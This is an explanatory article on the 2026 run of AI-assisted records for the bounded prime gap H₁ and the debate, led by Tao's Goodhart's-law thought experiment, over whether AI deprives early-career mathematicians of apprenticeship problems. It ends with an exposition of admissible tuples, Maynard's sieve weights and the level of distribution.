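# AI and the loss of apprenticeship problems for young mathematicians after the 2026 prime gap records

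## What happened to the prime gap record in September 2026?

An apprenticeship problem in mathematics is an open problem that a newcomer can solve, learning the methods of a field and earning a first standing in it. Early-career researchers, meaning doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and others without a permanent post, rely on such problems for training and credit. Credit is recognition, chiefly for being first, and hiring and promotion in mathematics depend on it. Many of these problems call for an incremental result, one that improves a known result by a limited amount, usually by refining existing methods. During 2026 AI systems began to produce such results, and far deeper ones, in days or hours, and mathematicians began to ask what problems beginners would learn on. An episode in number theory, about the distances between prime numbers, brought the question into the newspapers.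 Most of the episode took place within a single week.

### Primes and the gaps between them

A prime number is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. There are infinitely many primes, starting with 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. A prime gap is the difference between one prime and the next. Every gap is even except the gap of 1 between 2 and 3, because every prime after 2 is odd.

The average gap between primes near a number n is about the natural logarithm of n, so it grows from about 14 near one million to about 2,300 among numbers a thousand digits long. Individual gaps can be much longer or shorter. Long gaps are easy to construct because the numbers n! + 2, n! + 3 and so on up to n! + n are divisible by 2, 3 and so on up to n, so none of them is prime. It is harder to prove that short gaps keep occurring. Pairs such as 11 and 13, or 59 and 61, differ by only 2, and the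 twin prime conjecture, which remains open, is that there are infinitely many such pairs.

A prime gap bound is a weaker statement of the same type. It is a number B for which mathematicians have proved that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes differ by at most B. In symbols, if pₙ is the nth prime, they study

H₁ = lim inf (pₙ₊₁ − pₙ) as n → ∞,

which is the smallest gap that occurs infinitely often, and they try to push down the proven upper limit on H₁. The twin prime conjecture is the statement H₁ = 2. A bound of 246, as MathWorld's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* explains, means that at least one of the even numbers 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 246 occurs as a gap infinitely often, without any indication of which one. No computer search can establish such a bound, however many close pairs it turns up, because the claim covers infinitely many pairs. It takes a proof.

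The record before 2026 has a short history:

- **2005.** Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım showed that some gaps are as small as one likes compared with the average. Their method would also give a finite bound on H₁, on condition that primes spread themselves among arithmetic progressions somewhat more evenly than anyone could prove. A short version of the work, by Goldston (2005), in *Small Gaps between Primes Exist*, and three co-authors, became public that May.
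- **2013, spring.** Yitang Zhang proved a usable variant of the missing condition and obtained the first finite bound, 70,000,000.
- **2013, summer.** The first Polymath8 project, an open collaboration in which mathematicians worked together online, refined Zhang's techniques and finished at 4,680, as the project's own wiki page, Polymath's *Bounded gaps between primes*, records.
- **2013, November.** Maynard (2013), in *Small gaps between primes*, introduced a more flexible method and reached 600. Terence Tao arrived independently at a slightly weaker result at about the same time.
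- **2014.** The second project, Polymath8b, optimised Maynard's method and reached 246.

Mathematicians can prove a bound of 12 if they assume the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture about how primes are distributed, and a bound of 6 if they assume a generalised form of it. Without such assumptions, the best bound stayed at 246 for twelve years.

### The rumour and Stadlmann's preprint

On 22 August 2026, the account theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour on Mathstodon, a social network that many mathematicians use. According to the rumour, an AI company had lowered the bound "significantly" and was holding the result back for the greatest marketing effect, perhaps until it had a new model to launch. The post did not include the company's name or a figure for the new bound.

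Nine days later, on 31 August, the number theorist Julia Stadlmann posted a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. *Bounded gaps between primes* (Stadlmann, 2026) proved a bound of 240. The work reportedly took two years, and she did it without AI.

The drop from 246 to 240 is the smallest step available, because bounds of this kind come from a fixed list of values. Each value is the width of the narrowest pattern of k whole numbers that could all be prime together, as far as divisibility by small primes is concerned. The width is 246 for k = 50 and 240 for k = 49, so Stadlmann had lowered k by one. She needed polynomials of degree only 21, whereas Polymath8b had needed degrees up to 27 in its final computation, and she wrote that larger improvements should be possible. The obstacle was computing, since the matrices behind the proof took days to fill in and used a great deal of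 memory. She presented the result as a proof of concept "due to limited resources and limited time".

Stadlmann may have published a proof of concept, when a better number seemed within reach, because the rumour had put her under time pressure. theHigherGeometer (2026) guessed this in a post on 3 September, and a commenter on the discussion site Hacker News read her remarks in the same way. Stadlmann mentions no rival in her introduction or acknowledgements, but the preprint gives some support for the guess. She had developed more general results, intending to prove better bounds with them, but left them mostly unused "due to time limitations". She also promised to upload her code once she had had time to add comments. The preprint contains small slips: a maximum degree of 21 in the introduction becomes 19 later on, and the last section opens by promising to conclude the proof of 246, the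 old record. These details fit a paper finished in a hurry, but they do not show what she had heard, so the rumour is only a plausible explanation for the timing.

Her position matters here because the worry about apprenticeship problems concerns people without permanent posts, but press reports differ on where she works. Kowal (2026), in *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni*, an article for the Polish technology magazine Chip, places her at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), calls her an Oxford mathematician. The preprint's title page lists no affiliation. She was probably at Oxford earlier and is at Illinois now, since the first person she thanks for help "during different stages of this project" is James Maynard, who works at Oxford.

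Neither report gives her rank. A paper she made public in 2023, which *Advances in Mathematics* published in 2025, had already improved the corresponding bounds for runs of three, four, five and six primes, also by small amounts. The dates suggest that she was an early-career researcher some way past her first problem, but neither she nor her employer has said so.

### The first days of September

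Other results followed almost at once. Shiva Kintali's paper, dated 1 September, gives a bound of 236. According to MathWorld, Kintali directed Claude, ChatGPT and two open-weight models in developing the proof, and checked the programs, which OpenAI's coding tool Codex wrote. On 2 September Hanxin Zhang (not the Zhang of 2013) posted a preprint with a bound of 240, the same as Stadlmann's, and credited the proof to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Zhang may have made the claim public as early as 28 August, three days before Stadlmann posted hers. Lewulis (2026), in the October number theory paper *Clusters of primes revisited*, treats the two results as concurrent.

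On the morning of 3 September, Axiom Math, a company that builds AI systems for proving theorems, announced a further improvement. *A new bound for small gaps between primes*, the company's paper by Charton, Hong and colleagues, proves a bound of 212, though some reports give the figure as 220. The paper includes the pattern of 45 numbers, running from 0 to 212, from which the bound comes.

The Axiom result depends on Stadlmann's. Charton and colleagues write that the analytic ideas "originated from Stadlmann", and an appendix lists, statement by statement, what they took from her unchanged and what they strengthened. They sharpened three parts of the argument and used a distributed computing cluster to search for better parameters, an optimisation that Stadlmann had lacked the machines to do. Jesse Thorner, one of the nine authors, is also among the four mathematicians whom Stadlmann thanks.

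Nine people put their names to the mathematics. The only AI contribution the paper discloses is a computer-checkable certificate, which the company's system AxiomProver wrote on its own from instructions in ordinary language. It is therefore a little imprecise to say that an AI system beat her here.

Within hours, OpenAI announced a bound of 186 and credited the proof to GPT-6 Astra, a model it was launching at the same time. 凤凰网 reports that Tony Feng, a mathematician at Berkeley, told the Axiom team that their record had probably already been beaten. The same report quotes Ken Ono of the University of Virginia, who co-wrote the Axiom paper, calling it the craziest day in the history of number theory. For a few days the prime gap bound served as a benchmark, a task with a measurable score used to compare AI systems. The bound is a single number, lower is better, and anyone can rank the entries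 without following the proofs. By 11 September, when Mackenzie (2026) covered the story for *Science News* in *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it*, it had become a public controversy centred on OpenAI.

OpenAI's 186 result probably existed, at least in part, when Stadlmann released her 240. 凤凰网 and other outlets contrasted the twelve years people needed to get from 246 to 240 with the three days AI needed to get from 240 to 186, but the three-day figure is misleading because it measures the time between two publications, not how long the work took. OpenAI's paper is dated 30 August, the day before Stadlmann posted hers, and the rumour of a withheld result is older still. Commenters on Hacker News also noticed that the OpenAI paper's references list her new paper as "Forthcoming", which suggests that OpenAI's authors knew of it before it was public. The commenters disagreed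 about how far the OpenAI proof uses her latest ideas rather than her earlier published ones. The three-day figure is closer to the truth for Axiom, whose authors started from her preprint, though conversations with colleagues may have given them some warning of it.

theHigherGeometer noted that Tao had mentioned a third company, but could not work out which one. An anonymous Hacker News commenter believed, based on posts on X, that Anthropic had a similar result and had been slower to package it, but gave no figure. Neither MathWorld's list of the competing results, which runs to 7 September, nor Lewulis's list in October has an entry for Anthropic. The only documented role of Anthropic's Claude in lowering H₁ that week was as one of several tools used to obtain Kintali's bound of 236. Neither list includes a published proof of any figure that news reports attribute to Claude alone.

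### Checking the proofs

A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Axiom had already produced one for the older record. Aanegola, Alfarano and colleagues describe the procedure in *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*. People first wrote a blueprint that precisely states each definition and lemma and lists the earlier results it needs. AxiomProver then wrote Lean proofs in the blueprint's order, and the team reviewed the code and arranged it into a library.

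A formal proof may assume known theorems, in which case the computer certifies only the reasoning that follows from them. *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*, by Chen, Hariharan and colleagues, reports that the proofs of the bounds of 600 and 246 assume only the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, a standard result on how evenly primes spread among arithmetic progressions. The checks on the 2026 bounds vary much more. The table follows the account in MathWorld.

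| Bound | Source | What the computer check covers | What lies outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | Stadlmann | No formal proof; the argument includes a large matrix computation | The written argument |
| 240 | Hanxin Zhang | Finite calculations, in exact arithmetic | The analytic argument |
| 236 | Kintali | Finite calculations, in exact arithmetic | Analytic results from the literature |
| 212 | Charton and colleagues | The deduction of the bound, in Lean | Estimates on the distribution of primes; a numerical certificate with its own separate check |
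| 186 | OpenAI | The proof, in Lean, with two independent checking programs | Two established estimates for character sums; numerical bounds on integrals with their own separate check |

Both company results came with Lean files, but OpenAI's verify more of the proof. Axiom's Lean certificate assumes the five estimates adapted from Stadlmann, which contain much of the difficulty of the subject and which Charton and colleagues prove on paper. OpenAI's formal proof assumes two estimates that were already established, and a tool called Comparator confirmed that the theorems in the files matched the statements the company had specified. OpenAI's bound of 186 therefore has the most thorough machine checking of the five results, and Stadlmann's has the least. As is traditional in mathematics, her proof depends on expert readers to check it. Publication helped with this, because the Axiom team worked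 through her argument closely enough to rebuild it. Lewulis writes that Stadlmann "established" her bound and that the later preprints "claim" theirs, which perhaps reflects how number theorists are used to granting trust more than how thoroughly each result has been checked.

### The bound since 3 September

The bound fell again the next day, with *Prime gaps at most 182* (GPT-6 Astra, prompted by Romyar Sharifi, 2026), a manuscript dated 4 September on the UCLA mathematics department's website. Song and Yue (2026) submitted *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* to the Cryptology ePrint Archive the same day. The preprint proved a bound of 236 and presented it as an improvement on Stadlmann's 240. By the time the archive approved it on 9 September, at least three bounds below 236 were in circulation.

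Since then, the bound on H₁ seems to have settled. The October survey of the field in Lewulis includes the papers from Axiom, OpenAI, Kintali, and Song and Yue, but it omits the 182 manuscript and lists no lower bound. So 182 is the lowest bound that has been circulated, and 186 is the lowest that specialists have cited in their own papers.

Work has shifted to related records for short intervals containing three or more primes. H₂ is the smallest distance that infinitely often separates a prime from the second prime after it. Polymath8b had shown that H₂ is at most 398,130, and Stadlmann's 2025 paper lowered this bound to 396,504. Lewulis cut it to 31,140 by finding a better family of functions for the method's central optimisation. GPT-5.6 Sol had suggested a central idea early in the project, and OpenAI and Anthropic models later helped with the programs and the search for errors. Before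 Lewulis's paper appeared, Mark Patrick Roeling had posted slightly weaker bounds using a different approach, and Annanay Kapila had reached 20,370 using techniques from OpenAI's August paper.

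## What is the argument that AI takes away the problems young mathematicians learn on?

In September 2026 a column in the Indian newspaper Mint used the prime gap episode to warn more generally that AI may automate away the incremental problems through which early-career researchers learn their field. The column relied on posts about the episode that Terence Tao, who works at the University of California, Los Angeles, and proposed the first Polymath8 project in 2013, wrote on Mathstodon between 3 and 5 September. Tao was concerned mainly with what mathematics as a whole loses when companies treat an open problem as a benchmark, and the training of newcomers is one part of that.

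### Four premises

The thesis leaves several steps unstated. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Newcomers learn a field by obtaining modest new results in it.
2. AI now obtains such results sooner than newcomers do.
3. Once someone has published a result, it no longer offers a newcomer the same training or credit.
4. Nothing else supplies that training and credit.

If all four are true, newcomers will get less training and less credit than they used to.

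Few mathematicians would deny that solving small open problems is a good way to learn. The argument works only if this work also teaches something that people do not get from courses, reading, or reworking known proofs. If a student could learn as much from a well-chosen exercise with a known answer, AI could solve every small open problem without harming anyone's education.

The claim about speed is easier to support. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future*, an essay from MIT's mathematics department, that large language models can now generate a decent result "within an hour, with minimal or no intervention by a human mathematician". Their claim is about results in general, though, and a student loses a particular problem only if somebody tries a model on it. Most modest problems are too obscure to attract a company looking for publicity. Prime gaps were unusually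 exposed because they are famous and progress on them is measured by a number. But trying a model on a problem takes very little effort. The lowest bound in circulation, in *Prime gaps at most 182*, came from one mathematician prompting GPT-6 Astra, so a curious colleague may be as much of a threat to a student's problem as a company is.

The premise about published results is close to true by definition for credit, which goes chiefly to whoever is first. It is much less obvious for training, because a student can still look for a proof unaided after one has been published. The student loses something more indirect, the experience of working on a problem without knowing whether a given method will solve it, which is part of learning research. A student also has less reason to spend a year on a question when the answer is easy to look up, and a supervisor has less reason to suggest it.

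A single good substitute would defeat the last premise. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, recalls that he used to face "a giant textbook for 500 pages" before he could use tools from an unfamiliar area, without knowing whether they would apply to his research. AI now directs him to the results he needs, and he feels more motivated to read them. This helps him find and read mathematics, which is a real gain in learning, but the premise concerns learning to create it.

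The argument is about how people become mathematicians, so optimism about the profession as a whole does not settle it. In *Letter to young mathematicians*, Slijepcevic (2026), a professor in Zagreb who also runs a company, calls the present upheaval "creative destruction" and believes that mathematicians are more needed than ever. Even if he is right about demand, those mathematicians will still need a way to learn.

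### Loss of skill, credit and ideas

András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, complains in *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that recent statements often conflate mathematicians' fears for their jobs with the aim of research and the value of mathematics in education. The argument about apprenticeship problems can cause similar confusion, because it covers three losses that affect different people.

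Young mathematicians who never struggle with an unsolved problem may never learn to judge which approaches are promising or when to abandon one. The damage would take years to appear, since even a doctoral student who gets this training in 2026 might not do important work until the 2030s.

Someone can lose credit for work on a problem even if they learned everything they could from it and no AI solved it first. Hiring committees have treated the quality of a person's publications as a proxy for mathematical ability, but a post on Matt Baker's blog, *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), describes the two as "rapidly diverging". A paper that a model could have written is weaker evidence of a person's ability. In *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, Buckmaster (2026) writes that the profession must protect the ideas of graduate students and postdocs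 and recognise their contributions.

The third loss is of ideas that never reach the people who might have used them. People who work on a problem for years often invent methods that matter more than the answer. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog on 9 September, Tao wrote that good open problems are "being mined in a non-renewable fashion" and may become scarce. He meant that a problem can stimulate new mathematics only while it is open, so a company that solves it without passing on any understanding has used it up.

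These losses can occur separately. A student who spends two years on a problem and is beaten to the solution in the final week loses credit but keeps the skill. If a student instead prompts a model for a proof and publishes it, they may gain credit while learning little. A company that solves a problem with an obscure proof can deprive the field of ideas, even if no newcomer was working on that problem.

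### Tao's imagined history

Tao supports the worry mainly with a thought experiment about what would have happened to the prime gap problem if AI companies like today's, with their interest in benchmarks, had existed in 2005. *陶哲轩：假如AI早来20年，张益唐还在刷盘子* (梦晨, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, retells his answer in detail.

The story begins with a real event, the 2005 method of Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım. Within a month, several AI companies start working on the problem, spend millions of dollars on computing, and push the bound down to the low three digits. Then progress stalls and the companies move on to the next benchmark. People now regard the problem as "saturated", meaning that only enormous computing power could take it further, and mathematicians move to other subjects. Hardly anyone is willing or able to work through what the AI systems produced. Nobody writes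 it up as a professional preprint, let alone a journal article, and the arguments never reach a classroom or a textbook.

In Tao's imagined timeline, one of the few mathematicians still in the area extracts the equivalent of Maynard's sieve from hundreds of pages of AI output around 2010. (A sieve is a technique for detecting primes by discarding numbers with small factors or giving them less weight.) The mathematician tells nobody, because any announcement would set off another rush. By 2012 they have failed to prove the full twin prime conjecture, even with the latest AI, and give up without publishing their partial results. In 2013 Yitang Zhang is still working in a sandwich shop, and Maynard has moved to another line of research. Tao's entry for 2026 contains only question marks.

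The bound in this story is about as good as the 246 that people reached in 2014, and it arrives nine years sooner, but without the mathematics that people developed to get there. Maynard's sieve became a standard tool for other problems in analytic number theory, and advanced courses now teach it. Polymath8b added more techniques, including a way to enlarge the range of functions that the sieve can use and a faster method for the numerical optimisation.

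Tao's thought experiment has less to do with apprenticeship than the Mint thesis might suggest. Zhang was in his late fifties when he proved his bound. He had left the sandwich shop years earlier and was a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, so he was hardly a beginner. Maynard, who finished his doctorate in 2013, more or less was a beginner, but Tao supposes only that he would have worked on something else, not that he would have gone untrained. The thought experiment is therefore mostly about the loss of ideas. It is a little about credit, since neither man would have had a record to claim, and hardly at all about skill.

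Tao had made a similar case on 3 September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. He imagined an autonomous system with enormous computing power running the whole search inside a company, out of public view. According to eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), which summarises the thread, this would technically solve the problem, but mathematics would gain almost nothing. Five days later OpenAI announced a solution to a Navier–Stokes problem.

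### Goodhart's law and the companies' choices

Tao used Goodhart's law to explain why a better number might come with so little mathematics. The law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In Tao's version, as 梦晨 reports it, optimising for a metric does not necessarily bring people closer to other things they value, such as the overall understanding of mathematics.

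The prime gap bound used to be a fairly good measure of how well mathematicians understood primes. Proving the first finite bound, 70,000,000, took a new theorem about how primes are distributed, and lowering it to 600 took a new sieve. A sharp drop was therefore good evidence that someone had a new idea. It is weaker evidence once people compete to lower the bound for its own sake, because they can also do that with more computing power or a long combination of small refinements that nobody else will need.

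Some evidence for this comes from Su Weijie, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania who also works for OpenAI. He told 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！*, an interview for the newspaper China Science Daily, that he had chosen the problem to test an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. The model reached 240 on 15 August and 188 fairly soon afterwards, but the last step, from 188 to 186, took more work than any other. Su said that the difficulty of a result is not proportional to the size of the number, and that 186 is not a major mathematical breakthrough. In his view, Zhang's 70,000,000 mattered far more because it changed what people thought they could prove.

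Su still called the result a substantive technical advance, though one that leaves the fundamental obstacle in place. The proof stays within Maynard and Tao's framework but makes fuller use of how certain numbers factorise, so the sieve works over a wider range. The bound fell a lot while understanding grew modestly, which is a milder failure of measurement than the one in Tao's story.

Tao thinks AI can be used in mathematics without causing this harm, and he cited Paul Erdős's problem 1026 as a case where AI and people had worked together well. According to 梦晨, he criticised companies because they chose to give up on human understanding, work without specialists, skip peer review, and use AI purely to reach a number. Tao considered this fairly harmless in 2025, when the tools could not solve whole problems alone, but by 2026 he thought it was hindering progress in mathematics.

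Tao (2026) therefore proposed on 5 September that AI companies compete to be the first to announce a new mathematical insight instead of a solution. A month later, in *Math 2.0*, the notes to a public lecture at Caltech, Tao (2026) attributed the current state of mathematics to an "excessive emphasis on automated solving of open problems by AI" and sketched a future in which AI tools help sustain the mathematical community.

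The description fits some companies better than others. Axiom's authors included several number theorists, and they acknowledged what they owed to Stadlmann. OpenAI also published a paper, but on its own website. Su told the newspaper that analytic number theory is not his field and that specialists should have the final word on the technical details.

Better choices by companies would also have a limited effect. A company that explains its proof clearly gives the field the idea, but it still takes the problem and the credit away from any student who was working on it. Restraint by companies would not stop other people from using their models to solve such problems. Kintali's 236, Hanxin Zhang's 240 and the manuscript with 182 all came from individuals using AI. Tao's diagnosis is therefore more convincing for lost ideas than for lost skill and credit.

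Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto places more of the responsibility on universities in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026). He expects AI to become better than people at most or all of mathematics soon. He considers it plausible that human understanding will then stall because of how academic institutions work, unless academic mathematics adapts. On this view, it would not be enough for AI companies to change their behaviour, since committees would still reward people for theorems that machines can produce more cheaply.

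### Testing the thought experiment

Tao's story depends on his choice of problem and on assumptions about how well anyone explains the AI proofs, how researchers respond to the threat of a rush, and whether people stay interested in a problem after machines have worked on it.

The assumption about explanation is the most doubtful. The methods of the first Polymath8 project got the bound down only to 4,680, so a bound in the low three digits would require something like Maynard's sieve. In Tao's scenario, AI systems discover the equivalent of that sieve within a month, but for five years nobody can turn the output into something readable, even with AI's help. A system that good at finding proofs, or a later one, might well be able to explain them. Litt thinks people can deepen their understanding of mathematics even as producing it depends less on them.

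The imagined history also rules out what happened in 2026, when an idea from an AI proof passed to another researcher within weeks. OpenAI released a 38-page paper, and 凤凰网 reports that it made the supporting files public in a repository called PrimeGaps186. By October, Annanay Kapila had used techniques from that paper to improve the record for runs of three primes.

Other events look more like Tao's version. Su says that Anthropic announced a bound of 188 on 3 September, just after Axiom's, while 梦晨 gives the figure for Anthropic's model as 260, which is worse than the 2014 record. The specialists' lists include no proof of either figure, which is close to Tao's picture of a score with no readable paper. In early October OpenAI released some 700 results at once, and Gambhir (2026), in *Why are we even doing all this?*, a guest post on Tao's blog, mocked them as "barely-readable facts" that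 might be true. The post is poor evidence about how readable the results are, because it is satire and Rikab Gambhir is a particle physicist. But 700 results are a lot for specialists to absorb, even if all of them are clearly written.

In the story, the mathematician of 2010 hides a good idea for fear of another rush. Tao has since said that something like this may be happening. In the passage that Willison reproduced, he wrote that incentives may now favour "no longer sharing any promising research directions with the broader community". Such secrecy is plausible for someone with a promising method but no theorem yet, because a company could take the method and finish first. Someone with a finished proof has reason to publish at once, before a rival does. Fear of AI competition should therefore lead mathematicians to share fewer early ideas and to publish finished work more hastily. Only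 the haste is easy to observe, because nobody can count the ideas that people keep to themselves.

Hiding the idea also makes sense only if other mathematicians give all the credit to whoever gets the best number. Axiom's paper gave Stadlmann her share. If mathematicians consistently credited the source of an idea this way, the mathematician of 2010 would have done better to publish than to work alone for two more years and end up with nothing.

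Most researchers had turned to other questions before any AI company worked on the problem. Polymath8b's final result took two weeks of computing, and after 2014 the bound did not move for twelve years. By Tao's definition, the problem was already close to saturated. The companies' work in September did not put the problem out of reach for everyone else, since the 182 manuscript appeared a day after OpenAI's announcement. The record for pairs of primes seems to have settled since then, but three months is too short to know whether people have lost interest.

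A more important difference is how quickly progress stalls. Many people had time to absorb the method of Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım in the eight years before Zhang's theorem appeared, but the companies Tao describes allow a single month. After Zhang's paper, several mathematicians raced to announce improvements. Tao now sees that race as an early sign of benchmark culture, because time pressure led them to cut corners in writing and checking. He responded in June 2013 by proposing Polymath8, which turned the rivals into collaborators. That race was slow enough for somebody to organise an alternative, whereas in September 2026 OpenAI overtook Axiom within hours.

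Finally, Tao chose a problem that he knew had gone well. Work on prime gaps produced a method that textbooks now include, so losing it would have harmed mathematics. Many other numerical records have fallen without producing a method worth teaching, and an AI rush at one of those would have done very little harm. The thought experiment is a believable account of how a valuable idea could be lost, but one favourable example doesn't show how often that would happen. The account would fail altogether if the companies, or anyone else, routinely turned AI proofs into clear expositions and mathematicians kept reading them.

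### How well does Stadlmann's case fit?

Newspapers presented Stadlmann as the person AI had harmed, so it matters which of the three losses she suffered. 韩 gives her rank as assistant professor, which in the United States is usually not yet a permanent post. The interview places her at Illinois State University, which adds to the disagreement over where she works. She is an early-career researcher in the sense that her rank suggests, but she was well past learning the basics. Maynard, who supervised her, told the press that computational methods are one of her strengths and were key to the result. Tao called the work an outstanding effort in the spirit of Polymath8b, and stressed that she had done it alone, with conventional numerical computing.

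She still got the training. She had worked on the problem for two years without AI, and had presumably learned most of what she could from it by the time the companies made their announcements.

She lost the chance to finish her work. 梦晨, citing Wikipedia, reports that she had a preliminary proof months earlier and was working on stronger results when she heard that OpenAI was about to release its own. She then posted the version she had and said she could not compete with a company's computing power. The account is second-hand, but it fits the signs of haste in the preprint and makes it more likely that the rumour caused them. It also matches a pattern Tao described a few days later, in which a mere rumour sets off an AI effort to solve a problem "before the original research project has time to reach its full potential".

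The effect on her credit is harder to judge. Her bound was the record for three days, whereas the previous one had lasted twelve years. But she was the first to publish an improvement on 246, and she may owe that to the rumour. According to Su, OpenAI's model had matched her 240 on 15 August and gone well beyond it by the end of the month. If she had heard nothing and kept polishing, OpenAI would probably have published first, and a later paper proving 240 would have attracted little notice. Instead, Tao praised her and she received international press coverage, which a step from 246 to 240 would not normally bring. theHigherGeometer called the companies' race an "unedifying spectacle", apparently repeating a phrase of Tao's, and much of the public sympathy went to her. A hiring committee may still not value a three-day record as highly as a long-standing one.

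Her ideas reached the field, since Axiom's paper reused and strengthened them within days. The stronger results she left out of the preprint did not, but she may still publish them.

The Mint thesis better fits the student who might have taken up the problem after her. Improving on her 240 would have been a good apprenticeship problem for a doctoral student, because the method was already in print, the target was clear and an expert had said there was room to improve. Axiom solved it in three days. No one can identify the student who would otherwise have spent a year on it, or know how much that student would have learned.

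## What does a mathematician learn by lowering a prime gap bound?

The argument about apprenticeship problems assumes that people learn things from research problems that courses and textbooks do not teach. Prime gap bounds are a good test of this because the proofs share the same main steps and several people who worked on them have described what they learned. The steps are to find a narrow pattern of whole numbers, choose weights that pick out primes, estimate how evenly primes spread among remainders, and solve a large optimisation problem. A lecturer could set parts of each step as an exercise, but other parts, such as discovering which assumption in a proof is unnecessary, are much harder to practise on a problem whose answer is in a book.

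### Admissible tuples

A tuple is an increasing list of k whole numbers, such as {0, 2, 6}. Adding the same number n to every entry gives a translate of the tuple. For example, n = 5 gives 5, 7 and 11, which are all prime. A tuple is admissible if, for every prime p, there is at least one remainder that no entry leaves when divided by p.

The tuple {0, 2, 6} is admissible. Its entries are all even, so none leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2. When divided by 3 they leave remainders 0, 2 and 0, so 1 is missing again. For a prime of 5 or more, three numbers are too few to produce every remainder. The tuple {0, 2, 4} fails because its entries leave remainders 0, 2 and 1 when divided by 3. One of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is therefore always a multiple of 3, so all three are prime only when they are 3, 5 and 7.

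According to the prime k-tuples conjecture, every admissible tuple has infinitely many translates made up entirely of primes. Nobody has proved this for any tuple with more than one entry. To bound prime gaps, mathematicians try to prove only that infinitely many translates contain at least two primes. Two primes in the same translate differ by at most the width of the tuple, which is its largest entry minus its smallest, so the width is a prime gap bound. Maynard's bound was 600, the width of the narrowest admissible tuple with 105 entries. Lowering the bound means making the proof work for tuples with fewer entries.

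Yitang Zhang's proof worked for k = 3,500,000, and he used a block of consecutive primes as his tuple. Other people soon found narrower tuples of the same length, which lowered the bound without changing the rest of his argument. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), a retrospective on the two Polymath8 projects, collects the accounts of ten people who took part or followed online. One of them, Andrew Sutherland of MIT, writes that Zhang's techniques were well outside his main expertise, but that the search for narrow tuples was "essentially self-contained". It required skill in designing search algorithms, and a good programmer could start on it without knowing any analytic number theory.

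Mathematicians finished this part of the problem without AI. Once other participants had lowered k far enough, the search methods were no longer needed, which Wouter Castryck, then a postdoctoral researcher, found a little disappointing. For the values of k that mattered in 2026, between 39 and 50, people could look up the narrowest tuple.

### Weights that pick out primes

To find translates with two primes, Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım studied a sum of the form

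S = Σ (P(n) − 1) w(n), over all n from N to 2N,

where P(n) is the number of primes among n + h₁, …, n + hₖ, the h's are the entries of the tuple, and the weights w(n) are never negative. A term is positive only if P(n) is at least 2. If S is positive, some translate in that range must therefore contain two primes, and if S is positive for every large N, there are infinitely many such translates.

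About one in log N numbers near N is prime, so a translate contains k/log N primes on average. This average falls below 1 as N grows, so equal weights do not work. The weights have to be larger when the numbers n + hᵢ have few small factors, so that the weighted average of P(n) rises above 1.

Maynard used weights of the form

w(n) = (Σ λ(d₁, …, dₖ))²,

where the sum runs over all choices of a divisor d₁ of n + h₁, a divisor d₂ of n + h₂ and so on, with the product of the divisors below some limit R. Squaring keeps the weights from being negative. In the earlier method λ depended only on the product of the divisors, whereas Maynard let it depend on each divisor separately. He built λ from a function F(t₁, …, tₖ), where tᵢ is the logarithm of dᵢ divided by the logarithm of R. The function is zero outside the region where the t's are non-negative and add up to at most 1.

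With these weights, the weighted average of P(n) approaches (log R / log N) × (J₁ + … + Jₖ)/I, where I is the integral of F² over the region. To get Jₘ, one integrates F over tₘ, squares the result, and integrates over the remaining variables. M_k is the largest value, or strictly the supremum, of (J₁ + … + Jₖ)/I over all choices of F. Finding M_k is a variational problem, meaning the unknown is a function rather than a number.

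A short calculation shows why the extra freedom mattered. The weights of Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım correspond to functions F = (1 − t₁ − … − tₖ)^l, for which the ratio is

2(2l + 1)k / ((l + 1)(k + 2l + 1)).

The factor 2(2l + 1)/(l + 1) equals 4 − 2/(l + 1), and k/(k + 2l + 1) is less than 1, so the ratio is always below 4. It gets arbitrarily close to 4 when l is large and k is much larger. An unconditional proof needs a ratio above 4, so the earlier method only just failed. With Maynard's more general functions, the ratio can grow without limit as k increases, and he found a function that gives a ratio above 4 for k = 105.

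A student could do the integral above as an exercise, but Maynard's step would be hard to set as one, because he had to notice that a restriction in a successful method was unnecessary. Atle Selberg had suggested similar weights decades earlier, and Goldston and Yıldırım had tried a version with tighter limits on each divisor. Maynard recalls in the Polymath retrospective that he had been stuck on modifications of this kind as a graduate student. When he went back to them several months later, he saw how to get past the obstacles. This gave him practice in returning to a failed attempt and working out why it had failed, which a student can get only after failing at something.

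### The level of distribution

The threshold of 4 comes from what mathematicians can prove about primes and remainders. To evaluate S, they have to count the primes that leave a given remainder on division by q, for many values of q, called moduli. Squaring the weights multiplies two products of divisors, so the moduli can be as large as R².

If primes were spread perfectly evenly, each remainder that shares no factor with q would get π(x)/φ(q) of the primes up to x. Here π(x) is the number of primes up to x and φ(q) is the number of such remainders. The primes have level of distribution θ if the errors in this estimate are negligible in total for moduli up to x^θ. In symbols, for every A > 0,

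Σ max |π(x; q, a) − π(x)/φ(q)| ≪ x/(log x)^A,

where the sum is over q up to x^θ, π(x; q, a) counts the primes up to x that leave remainder a, and the maximum is over the remainders a that share no factor with q. The symbol ≪ means "at most a constant times".

Since R² can be nearly N^θ, log R / log N is nearly θ/2. The weighted average of P(n) can therefore get close to θM_k/2, and it exceeds 1 if

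M_k > 2/θ.

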